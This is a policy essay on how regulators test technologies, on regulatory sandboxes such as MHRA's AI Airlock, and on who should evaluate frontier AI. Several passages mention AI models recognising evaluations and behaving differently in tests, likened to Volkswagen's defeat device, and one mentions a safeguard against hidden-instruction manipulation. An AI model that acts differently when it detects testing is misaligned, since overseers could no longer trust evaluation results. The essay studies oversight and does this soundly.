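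The Volkswagen case closely resembles that of AI models that recognise evaluations, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software to deceive, so investigators could find the code and prosecutors could charge people. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending it. Investigators could also easily check the cars by measuring their nitrogen oxide emissions on the road and comparing them with the laboratory results. For AI, the nearest equivalent is the developers' own records of how people use their models.

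### Aircraft

Some safety requirements are too strict to verify by testing. American rules say that a failure which would prevent an airliner from flying and landing safely must be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes this to mean about once in a billion flight hours. To support that claim with 95% confidence, testers would need some three billion hours of flying without such a failure. Manufacturers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of parts and assumptions about how pilots will react, and someone has to check the calculation.

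The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do much of this checking on its behalf, because it has too few engineers to do it all. Boeing had a unit that did this when it developed the 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. The plane had a system called MCAS that automatically pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and extended the system to lower speeds.

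Boeing's safety analysis did not class a false activation of MCAS as catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. A House of Representatives committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA about this. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

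An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, to assess it independently. A House committee's 2020 report blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's weak oversight. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the system, so the company was partly responsible for the FAA's ignorance. By then, Congress had tightened the rules on delegating certification work to manufacturers and required them to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

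Delegation did not always end this way. No American passenger airline had a major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and for nearly all of that time manufacturers' employees did much of the FAA's checking. The arrangement failed on MCAS, a new system that changed late in development. A government test of the original MCAS would have helped the FAA little, because the planes that crashed had a later version. The FAA needed engineers who understood the system well enough to ask what had changed, and it needed the company to tell them.

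### Face recognition

In the other four fields, the regulator helped decide what counted as proof. In face recognition, NIST built the tests but has never regulated the technology. It called them the Face Recognition Vendor Test from 1999 to 2023, according to its slides published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. Companies submit their programs, and NIST runs them on its own collections of photographs and publishes the error rates. A 2014 NIST report covered searches among up to 1.6 million people. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* describes a 2019 study of how nearly 200 programs performed on different groups of people. In many of the programs, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones.

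State legislators could then use these scores in their laws. In 2021 Virginia barred local and campus police from using face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, according to the Virginia Public Access Project (2021). A year later it lifted the ban, as WTVR (2022) reported, under conditions that appear in the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*. Police could use only programs that NIST had tested and that had scored at least 98% true positives on one or more relevant sets of images, with "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. According to the Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), Virginia would be the first state to require a NIST evaluation.

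Virginia set a numerical limit without building a laboratory, but the number covered only part of the problem. A true-positive rate, like recall in the exam-camera example, does not count the innocent people a program picks out, and the law set no limit on those mistakes. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* criticised the bill because a good score on a single set of images would be enough. The law also gave no number for "minimal". The Virginia Commonwealth’s Attorneys’ Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a training document for police and prosecutors, describes the rule as 98% "across all demographic groups", which is stricter than the text of the law.

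State officials fixed some of this. The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) required 98% accuracy on at least five sets of images for programs that compare two photographs, or on three sets for programs that search a database. It told police to confirm with the seller that their version was the one NIST had tested. It also warned that fair results depend on trained examiners and sound investigation as well as accuracy.

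For searches, however, the list of approved programs used results from a setting in which the program always returns its closest match, however weak. Those results measure how often the right person comes first if that person is in the database. If the person is absent, the program still returns somebody. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after a search with a blurry image from a shop's camera. Virginia's law guarded against this kind of mistake without a test, by barring police from using a match to show probable cause for a warrant.

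Nobody found out how well the threshold worked. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024. In a survey, three of 154 departments said they had used it. The rest most often cited a lack of money, and only eight mentioned difficulty with the state's policy or reporting rules. The state police had the software but reported no searches, and gave it up in March 2024. The Department of Criminal Justice Services made no recommendations because it had no data.

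The 2022 act expired on 1 July 2026. For campus police, the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty* shows a return to the 2021 wording, which sets no NIST threshold and bans use without express permission. When the act expired, it still cited a test by a name that NIST had dropped three years earlier. This did little harm, but a legislature that relies on another institution's test cannot control how the test changes or whether it continues.

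### The five cases compared

| Field | Who built the test | Who ran it | Which came first | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | An engineers' association, then the regulator | Carmakers, with government checks | The rule, until a court delayed it | Dummies gave inconsistent readings, and later ones represented only average-sized men |
| Medicines | Medical researchers, with criteria set by the FDA | Drug companies | The general rule, then the detailed criteria | Short trials missed slow harms |
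| Emissions | California, then the EPA | Carmakers, with some repeats by the EPA | The test | Volkswagen's cars recognised it |
| Aircraft | Manufacturers, under FAA rules | Manufacturers, partly on the FAA's behalf | The rule | The FAA did not understand a new system |
| Face recognition | NIST | NIST | The test, by more than 20 years | The borrowed score left out false matches |

Government built the test at some stage in three of the five fields, but only NIST ran all the tests itself, and NIST was not the regulator. Whether the rule or the test came first does not predict which fields succeeded. Emissions regulation had its test first and still suffered one of the biggest frauds in regulatory history, while medicines regulation began with a loosely worded law and developed probably the most respected system of evidence of the five.

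Five well-known cases are a poor sample, though, because people remember regulators' scandals better than their routine work. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) chose cases more systematically in *Public vs Private Bodies*, comparing nine systems for checking high-risk industries, eight American and one European. These include checks on airliners, medical software, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, company accounts and radio devices. For each system, they asked who develops the checks, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

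They also rated each industry from 1 to 3 on seven factors, such as how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could suffer, how much it costs to verify a company's claims and how sensitive the information is. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66, aviation 2.43 and medical software 2.29, while company accounts and radio devices averaged 1.43. Public bodies did more of the work themselves in the high-scoring industries, whereas private firms test most radio devices under government supervision. Even for nuclear cybersecurity, the plants' own staff help develop the checks and collect evidence, though only public bodies judge that evidence.

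Advanced AI scored from 1.7 to 2.86 because Stein and colleagues could not settle how dangerous or uncertain it is. If the high end is right, they argue, governments should run the most sensitive evaluations themselves and could leave more routine checks to supervised private firms. They estimate that a country with a large AI industry would need hundreds of public staff for this. The FAA had about 1,800 people on comparable work and the FDA about 1,200 for medical devices, of whom 70–90% were technical specialists. Adjusted to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, those figures come to 600–900 for the FAA and 100–200 for the FDA. The industry has grown a lot since, and Stein and colleagues call the estimates rough. Still, AISI, with over a hundred technical experts, is at the bottom of the combined range, and CAISI is well below it.

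The study's ratings rely on crude measures, such as the number of pages of technical standards in an industry, and do not measure whether any system worked. For example, the study places aviation among the industries where public bodies are heavily involved at every step. That may be true on paper, but the FAA had little involvement in the case of MCAS.

Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medicine gained much of their expertise while they were already regulating. They then wrote more standardised guidance and, over time, handed some of the checking to private firms. This supports the idea that a government should test early and often. But those regulators could demand information from companies whenever they wanted it, and neither AISI nor CAISI can do that.

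### Where AI differs

The most obvious difference between crash tests and AI tests is how quickly they go out of date. In 1971 the car safety agency noted that it could legally "freeze" its dummy's design with detailed drawings. This works because human bodies hardly change, so a good dummy can stay in use for decades. The best AI models solved AISI's harder cyber tasks within months.

Tests of AI models would also have trouble meeting the definition of "objective" in the Chrysler case, which called for identical results under identical conditions. Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network in three of ten attempts under the same conditions. A legal limit would therefore have to apply to a success rate. This is possible, since drug trials also deal in averages, but it would make the rule longer and give companies more to dispute.

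General-purpose AI models are also harder to test than drugs because they have so many uses. The FDA approves a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, and can ask for a trial of exactly that use. The same AI model may write a school essay and search a company's software for weaknesses, and Stein and colleagues point out that the number of possible uses has no limit. Medicine offers a partial solution. The FDA reviews a drug's main use, but American doctors can legally prescribe it for conditions the FDA never considered, and the FDA relies on their judgement and reports of side effects for those uses. AI companies could also name the uses they have tested, but there is no equivalent of a doctor to judge whether a model suits an untested use.

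Other regulators could also agree on what they were trying to reduce. The EPA measures grams of a gas. Car engineers spent years working out how much force a skull can withstand, partly by experimenting on donated bodies, so that they could estimate likely injuries from the readings in a crash dummy's head. No comparable research connects a model's score at hacking a simulated network with the number of hospitals that criminals will attack. Until it exists, any numerical limit on hacking ability will rest largely on judgement.

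The history of drug regulation suggests that a regulator can do useful work while tests are still being developed. In 1938 there was no agreed numerical measure of drug safety, and Congress did not try to write one. It required companies to produce evidence, let officials reject inadequate evidence, and left the methods to improve over the following decades. The FDA could regulate this way because its reviewers could judge the evidence and a company that refused to provide it could not sell the drug.

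## Do sandboxes tell regulators what they need to know?

The early drug reviewers learned their job by judging real products while the methods were still developing. A regulatory sandbox is a deliberate attempt to do the same on a small scale. The regulator supervises a trial of a few products under agreed conditions to see how the products behave and to find out where its own rules are unclear or out of date.

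Unlike an evaluation, a sandbox usually deals with a finished tool with a particular job, such as writing up a doctor's notes, and ideally it continues once the tool is in use. An evaluation might show that 1% of the notes contain a mistake. A sandbox can also show whether doctors catch the mistakes and whether the law treats the tool as a medical device.

Sandboxes differ in how much real use they involve. The sandbox that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened in 2016, a well-known early example, lets financial firms test products on real customers. The best-documented sandbox for AI, the AI Airlock run by Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has so far kept the products it tests out of decisions about patients.

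### From entry to report

The Airlock's pilot followed the usual steps. In autumn 2024 MHRA received about 40 applications, shortlisted nine and admitted five. Applicants needed a product that might benefit patients, raised a regulatory problem and was ready for testing. One company then became insolvent, so four finished. MHRA charged no fee, but the companies paid for their own tests and found their own data, according to its *AI Airlock pilot cohort*.

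Each company then signed terms of engagement that were not legally binding and agreed a test plan with an MHRA case manager. MHRA made clear that joining did not count as approval. In other sandboxes, the regulator may also relax a rule during the trial or promise not to fine a firm that keeps to the plan.

During testing, the companies and MHRA met at least weekly. Tests could take place in a workshop with outside experts, on a computer, or in a hospital, where the product ran alongside normal care without affecting it. Testing ended in March 2025, and each company wrote up its case. MHRA combined these accounts in its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), which made 40 recommendations.

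A second round ran from April 2025, with seven products chosen from 51 applications. Three went through practical tests, and four took part only in workshops. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) explains that "real-world" testing in this round meant using past or synthetic data. The term therefore overstates how realistic the tests were.

### What the Airlock found

| Product | Question | What came out |
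|---|---|---|
| AutoImpression (Philips), summarises radiology reports | Can AI models write and check artificial test data? | The AI judge scored poorly written human reports inconsistently |
| SmartGuideline (AutoMedica), answers doctors' questions | Does tying answers to official guidelines stop invented ones? | No inventions in 436 questions, against 23 from a baseline model |
| OncoFlow, suggests cancer treatments | How should it explain itself? | Clinicians wanted more detail for riskier decisions |
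| FAMOS (Newton's Tree), monitors other AI tools | Can live monitoring reveal risks early? | Readers at one hospital agreed with the AI more as time went on |
| TORTUS, writes clinical notes | When does note-taking become medical advice? | Many notes showed signs of straying beyond note-taking |
| Nu & Aegis (Numan), supports weight loss | When does a wellness app become a medical device? | Several low-risk features can add up to a medical one |
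| Safe Summarisation (NHS England), writes discharge summaries | How should the maker control updates? | The measures used for monitoring can also decide whether an update goes ahead |
| Eye2Gene, detects genetic eye disease | How do you monitor a tool with few patients? | A statistical change may not matter clinically |
| DeepX AI, sorts skin lesions by urgency | How do you spot bias across skin tones? | A good overall score can hide a poor one for some patients |
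| PANProfiler (Panakeia), analyses bowel cancer slides | Which measures of accuracy fit, and when is an update significant? | A better version raised a question that current guidance does not clearly answer |
| Octopath, looks for cancer on slides | What if the AI sees more than the pathologist? | The company reported 32% more dividing cells than pathologists found |

*The first four products were in the pilot and the other seven in the second round.*

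TORTUS produced the most useful result. The company tested two safety mechanisms, first in a controlled setting and then on a copy of the live system. One removed invented content and worked in both. The other was meant to stop people manipulating the tool with hidden instructions. In the controlled tests it cut the number of notes that strayed beyond their purpose, but it made no significant difference on the live copy, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the tool. Controlled tests alone would have made the second mechanism look much more valuable than it was.

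With the mechanisms off, about 39% of real-world notes contained content that may have gone beyond the company's stated purpose for the product, such as a suggested diagnosis. With them on, the figure was 20%, which is a large improvement but still a fifth of the notes.

In the workshops, MHRA learned more about its rules than about any product. In Britain a product's legal status depends on its "intended purpose", which the maker states. Participants took disclaimers and careful wording seriously when they discussed this in the abstract, but when they looked at worked examples, they mostly judged a product by what it did. Experts advising the programme also noted that nobody verifies the stated purpose of a device in the lowest risk class when it enters the market. A regulator could find that gap by reading its own procedures, but it is easier to see why it matters when looking at a specific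 product, such as a weight-loss app.

Both rounds also raised doubts about relying on a doctor to check the AI's work. In the FAMOS study, readers of chest X-rays in Glasgow agreed with the AI more often over time, while those in Leeds did not. Glasgow's four readers were trainees, some working at night. Three of the four in Leeds had more than ten years' experience, and all worked normal hours. MHRA's summary called the Glasgow result a pattern of over-reliance, but the case study said only that it might suggest over-reliance and that a single reader could have been driving the trend. The more cautious wording is right because the study had only eight readers.

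Other results need similar care. SmartGuideline invented no advice in its answers to 436 questions, but by the arithmetic for clean trials given earlier, its true rate of invention could be as high as about 0.7%. At that rate, a tool that thousands of doctors use every day would give a lot of invented advice.

A bigger problem is that the Airlock did not give the regulator tests of its own. In the pilot, MHRA's team did not see the test datasets or review the companies' technical files. In the second round, the companies carried out all the practical tests and analysed the results themselves, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, though MHRA helped to shape the questions and methods. MHRA reasonably defends this on the grounds that the aim was to find regulatory problems, not to approve products.

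### Did any rules change?

The law has changed very little so far. MHRA's *AI Airlock* states that MHRA's reports are not formal guidance. They fed into a National Commission that advised MHRA on regulating AI in healthcare. The Commission published 44 recommendations in September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October. Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) notes that this brought no immediate legal changes.

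The Airlock's clearest possible effect is on "predetermined change control plans". In such a plan, a company agrees in advance which updates it may make to a device and which checks each update must pass, so it doesn't need a fresh assessment every time. Companies in the Airlock said it was a serious barrier that the law didn't provide for these plans, and MHRA's second report recommended that it should. But draft regulations that included the plans came out while MHRA was still writing that report. The Commission recommended them too, and the American FDA already uses them, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. The Airlock may have improved the British version, but Britain would probably have adopted the plans without it.

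Woodnewton, the research agency that evaluated the second round, found that participants were very satisfied with how MHRA ran it but wanted it to produce clearer guidance. One told the evaluators that "the real value" would come when the lessons reached guidance and regulation. Technical experts also thought testing needed six to twelve months, but the companies had about five.

The third round opened for applications in October 2026 and will focus on monitoring devices after they go on sale. It has £1.2 million a year for three years. A separate MHRA sandbox comes closer to observing real use. MHRA's *Pioneering AI health innovations regulatory sandbox launched* describes London Region I, announced in June 2026, in which up to ten AI devices will be used in live clinical settings under the regulator's oversight. In July, MHRA was still inviting companies and hospitals to express interest,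 so it is too early for findings.

### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore has relied more on outside testers. In February 2025 its media and technology regulator and the AI Verify Foundation, a body the regulator set up, began a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested applications in use or close to it, such as customer service and document tools, rather than the underlying models. The organisers concluded that the risks worth testing depend heavily on where a company uses the product, that suitable test data rarely exists in advance, and that testers often need to examine the steps inside an application as well as its final answer. Like MHRA after the Philips case, they also advised caution in using AI models as judges.

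This arrangement dealt with one weakness of the Airlock, since the company was no longer the only one examining its product. But the testers still had a commercial interest in pleasing clients, and the pilot was partly meant to help a testing industry grow. The pilot later became a permanent sandbox.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring each member state to have at least one sandbox, on its own or jointly with others, by the postponed deadline of August 2027. It is unclear how many are open, partly because some existing schemes, such as the French data protection authority's, were not designed around the Act. Spain started early, creating the legal basis for its sandbox in 2023. It chose 12 high-risk systems in 2025 and later published practical guides to the Act's requirements, which were useful to companies because the harmonised standards were late.

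A company gets more out of an EU sandbox than out of the Airlock. It receives an exit report that can help it show compliance, and authorities cannot fine it for breaches during the trial if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith. It remains liable for any harm it causes to others. These benefits give companies a stronger reason to join, but also a stronger reason to show officials only what will look good in the exit report.

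Britain may add a broader power, covering the whole economy, through the Regulating for Growth Bill announced in May 2026. It might resemble the AI Growth Lab, which the government proposed in October 2025. Under that proposal, officials would suspend or adjust particular rules for licensed firms for a limited time, while keeping protections such as consumer rights in place. Without such a power, a regulator can relax a rule only where existing law allows it. The Airlock has mainly examined how current rules apply, so its record is weak evidence about what would happen if officials suspended them.

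### Regulation or promotion?

Some critics have always seen sandboxes as a favour to industry. In 2018 Maria Vullo, then New York's chief financial regulator, rejected sandboxes for financial firms, saying "Toddlers play in sandboxes. Adults play by the rules." The political scientists Eric Brown and Dóra Piroska later called the FCA's sandbox "riskwashing", meaning that official supervision makes risky products look safer than they are.

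Some evidence supports the charge. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox than similar firms that had not yet entered. That may be because the sandbox reduced real uncertainty about the firms, but investors may also have taken admission as an endorsement. Companies in the Airlock pilot told its evaluators at the University of Nottingham that they had gained a higher public profile and more legitimacy. The MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, presented the London sandbox as proof that regulation can be "an enabler for innovation, not a barrier".

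Supporters answer that regulators learn things they would not learn from consultations. One company told the Nottingham evaluators that regulators usually paraphrase the law in their guidance, whereas the Airlock let them "venture into the grey". Some of the recommendations would also give companies more to do. MHRA's second report proposed guidance on proving that human oversight works, suggested that MHRA consider publishing each device's stated purpose, and recommended that makers check regularly whether added features have turned a product into something else. The change plans would save companies work, but patients also benefit when a maker can fix a biased skin-cancer tool quickly.

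So I don't think the Airlock has been deregulation in disguise. That criticism is more likely to apply to sandboxes that suspend rules, or that officials judge by how quickly products reach the market.

### What a few volunteers can prove

The Airlock has admitted 12 companies from about 91 applications, and 11 have finished. The MHRA picked products that were ready to test and raised interesting problems, so they are not a representative sample of medical AI. The companies also all volunteered. Firms that want to spend months discussing their weaknesses with a regulator are probably more careful than firms that don't, and the regulator most needs to know about the careless ones.

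How much this matters depends on the claim. One product can show that a rule is ambiguous, as the PANProfiler update did for the rules on significant changes, or that a safeguard may pass in the laboratory but do nothing in practice. But eleven products can't show how often AI note-takers stray into diagnosis, or whether a new rule would reduce harm. To find that out, MHRA needs reports on devices already on sale, including those whose makers would never apply to a sandbox.

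### Why it suits a medical tool better than a frontier model

A medical or banking tool has a stated purpose, known users and an existing regulator with rules to check it against. Officials can limit a trial to one hospital or a few hundred customers, compare the results with what staff did before, and stop the trial if something goes wrong. A bank can refund customers its software overcharges. The mistakes that matter are often common enough to turn up in a trial of that size.

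A frontier model has no single purpose, and the worst outcomes are rare or involve someone trying to cause them. The people in a sandbox have agreed to follow its conditions. TORTUS's second safeguard looked useless in the sandbox because nobody attacked it. A frontier model's safeguards are there to stop attackers, so regulators would learn almost nothing about how well they work from a trial with cooperative users. If the developer later releases the model's weights, no regulator can withdraw it.

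Limited releases, such as Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected partners, are the closest thing to a sandbox for these models. Officials could learn from them, but a sandbox also needs agreed questions and a final report. The American government published neither for the restricted releases of 2026.

Sandboxes are more promising for the products that companies build on top of frontier models. Airlock participants told MHRA that an outside supplier's model can change how a device behaves in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. MHRA can require the device's maker to watch for this, but the maker may not know what changed or why. The supplier would know more, but no frontier developer has yet taken part in the Airlock.

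## If the government does not build the tests, who should?

In the Airlock, companies tested their own products and MHRA studied the results. Most AI rules elsewhere also rely on companies checking themselves. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI in 20 jurisdictions. Ninety provide for self-assessment and 30 allow an independent third party to do the work, including a few that offer a choice and are counted in both groups. Only six of the 136 are in binding law. Most of the provisions name a type of test, such as red-teaming, without saying which benchmark to use or what would count as failing, so a company can often choose the test, run it and decide whether it has passed.

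A government that wants something stronger can pay others to write tests, or require companies to bring in outsiders, instead of writing every test itself. The better option depends on the danger and on whether the outsiders are free to displease the company.

### Four ways to get a test built

Thurnherr and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe four arrangements for building an AI test. Government staff can build it, a contractor can build it for the government, an outside group can build it with a grant, or the AI developer can build it. They suggest first asking who is capable of building a particular test, and then which of them are suitable. Capability depends mostly on understanding the danger, knowing how to get a model to perform at its best and having access to it. Suitability depends more on whether the builder can keep secrets and whether it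 has anything to gain from the result.

Government staff can work with secret information and have no product to sell. The main problem is recruiting them. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Officials can also come under political pressure, as CAISI's staff have this year.

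A contractor brings skills that the government can't hire, and officials still decide what the test should measure. But the few firms that do this work often also work for AI developers. Irregular, for example, has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. A government hiring such a firm would want to know how much of the firm's income comes from the companies to be tested.

Grants suit questions that neither officials nor companies are keen to ask, since the researchers choose the subject. But the researchers may depend on someone else for computers and models. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 evaluation projects concerned with Africa. They distinguished control over what to test from control over the computing, data, money and model access that testing requires. Teams that controlled only what to test were at most partly independent.

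Testing bodies can have the same problem. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. There is no record of Kenya running any of the models, and it may not have been able to repeat the test alone. Adan and colleagues also treat a grant as more secure than free credits from an AI company, such as those supporting Britain's new biosecurity initiative, because the company can withdraw the credits.

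Developers know their models best and can test them during training, long before anyone else sees them. It would be foolish to do without their tests, but also to rely on them alone, because a bad result can delay a product and a company can miss a danger in good faith, as Anthropic did before its models attacked real organisations.

### A weapons test and a hiring test

| Who builds it | Does the model help someone make a nuclear weapon? | Does a hiring tool favour some applicants? |
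|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Best placed, because they hold the secrets | Can choose the measure and the limit, but lack employers' data |
| Contractor | Suitable if its staff have security clearance | Suitable for a standard version of the test |
| Grant-funded group | Unsuitable for the secret part | Good at finding kinds of bias that others missed |
| Developer | Can supply the model and help with elicitation, but can't see the questions | Useful for early checks, but has a stake in the result |

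For the weapons test, specialists would write questions whose answers are secret, put them to the model on a secure government computer and score the replies. Even the scores might be sensitive, since they could reveal which knowledge matters most, so the developer might learn only that its model reveals too much about a certain subject. Nobody outside government can do this without clearance, and no company would have a commercial reason to pay for it.

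The results would still be hard to interpret. The researcher Luca Righetti has argued that a model which fails such a test is probably safe in that respect, but a model which passes may not be dangerous, because answering questions is different from helping a novice to build something. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), he recommends first identifying the evidence that would persuade policymakers to act, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, and then working backwards to design the test. Such a trial would use a harmless task in place of the real one, and only officials with the secret knowledge could judge how similar the two were.

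Employers need to test hiring tools on the people who actually apply to them, and almost nothing about such a test is secret. Suppose a tool shortlists 60 of 200 male applicants and 42 of 200 female applicants. The rates are 30% and 21%, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.70. American guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool would deserve a closer look. The same tool might score 0.90 at another employer with different jobs and applicants, so one government test of the underlying model would show very little about the tool's effect at any particular employer.

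Here the government chooses the measure and the limit, and requires an independent party to check the calculations. New York City, for instance, has enforced a requirement for independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. With a common measure, two employers can hire different auditors and still get comparable results.

### The case for private auditors

Tests for hacking and loss of control are harder to assign than either of these examples. Private experts know as much about these risks as officials do, but testing requires close access to the developer's models. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both companies and non-profits, to do much of this work.

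Their audits would cover the company as well as its models. Auditors would look at how well it protects its models from theft, how its own staff use models it hasn't released, and how managers decide that a release is safe. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance:

- **Level 1** is about the best that anyone does today. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and can vouch only for a particular system.
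- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information and has them assess the whole company.
- **Level 3** takes still less on trust.
- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any deception by the company that was serious enough to matter.

They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and, soon, level 2 for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. So the audits possible now could catch carelessness and wishful thinking, but would not reliably catch a company that set out to cheat, as Volkswagen did.

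Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors partly because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and speed to do everything themselves. Some members of Congress want the government to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess developers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, expects IVOs to compete on quality, price and speed, and to stay honest because the Commerce Department could revoke their licences. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, gives a blunter reason not to simply fund CAISI to run the tests: "Because the tests don’t exist yet."

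That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because private firms would start with the same gaps. Nobody has a good test of how a model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested, and AISI and CAISI have already built hacking tests that private auditors would be glad to have. A better version is that several firms trying different methods will probably find good ones faster than a single office would. But their results may be hard to compare, as AISI's and CAISI's already are.

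The market would also be tiny. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, points out that there are only about five frontier developers, and that at this scale a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry created from nothing. With five possible clients, an auditor that lost one might lose a fifth of its income or more. There could also be too few auditors. The conservative newsletter Amuse on X warns in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* that if only three auditors qualify and each appointment takes months, the queue will work like a ban on new competitors.

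Some of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models, so they could gain if the law required more assessments. That is a good reason to look closely at who would control the auditors, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong, and the paper discusses its difficulties openly.

### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

At the moment developers do all three. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the developer or by firms the developer has picked. This overlooks the work of testing bodies but fairly describes private assessment. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can strongly influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish, usually under contracts that nobody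 else sees.

A developer can also end its relationship with a tester. When AISI lost access to American models in September, the story made international news and ministers spent weeks getting access back. A private firm that asked awkward questions might not have its contract renewed, and a confidentiality clause could stop it from explaining why.

Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That would stop a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but on its own it would not stop the company from replacing a strict evaluator with a more lenient one the following year.

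Financial auditing offers a partial model. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the auditors know that someone may check their work. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards that the government approves and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They would also make auditors disclose their financial ties, standardise contracts so that companies can't shop around for easy terms, and make people wait before moving between jobs at auditors and AI companies.

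The Federation's clearinghouse would go further by funding evaluators independently as well as accrediting them. Congress could get a similar effect by charging developers a fee and letting a public body assign the auditors. An assigned auditor would need time to learn how the company works, but could report bad results without worrying about losing next year's contract.

Other countries are borrowing from older forms of supervision. Schwab and colleagues found that independent checks mostly appear in rules on finance and data protection, rather than in laws written for AI. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates wants outside experts to carry out yearly cybersecurity reviews of firms that supply banks with AI. Draft laws in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit AI auditors. A bank can learn from a cybersecurity review whether its supplier is secure, but not whether the supplier's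 model could help someone make a weapon.

In July the Trump administration also considered a body of this older type, an independent regulator for frontier models. It would have been modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, citing Bloomberg). Two months later the administration chose the Accord, which leaves the companies to hire their own auditors.

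### What Congress might do

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump will still be president, so Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) treats the scope and timing of any AI law as uncertain. The main proposals differ widely on who should do which parts of the testing.

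| Proposal | Who examines the model | What can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | An order from the commerce secretary |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | The government withholding approval, which every covered model needs |
| FRONTIER Act (revised outline) | IVOs | A government order against a dangerous model |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The review, but only if it finishes on time |
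| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, alongside private assessors | Nothing in the evaluation itself |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal judge, at the department's request |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the first three and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. Its sponsors are the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test a model both before the company used it internally and before release. The earlier test matters because several of the summer's break-ins involved models still inside their developers' test systems. Models would have to meet government safety standards. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities and require a certain amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI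 research.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see changes as they happen and don't depend on an invitation. They may also adopt the company's views after a year there, so the government would need to rotate them. The draft's most obvious flaw is its timetable. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking tasks that models can complete would grow roughly fourteenfold in that time.

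Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff (2026) wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was one of the most promising ideas he had heard. His bill would rely on IVOs to do the checking, but it would also require a company to get official approval before releasing an advanced model, as drug companies must before selling a medicine.

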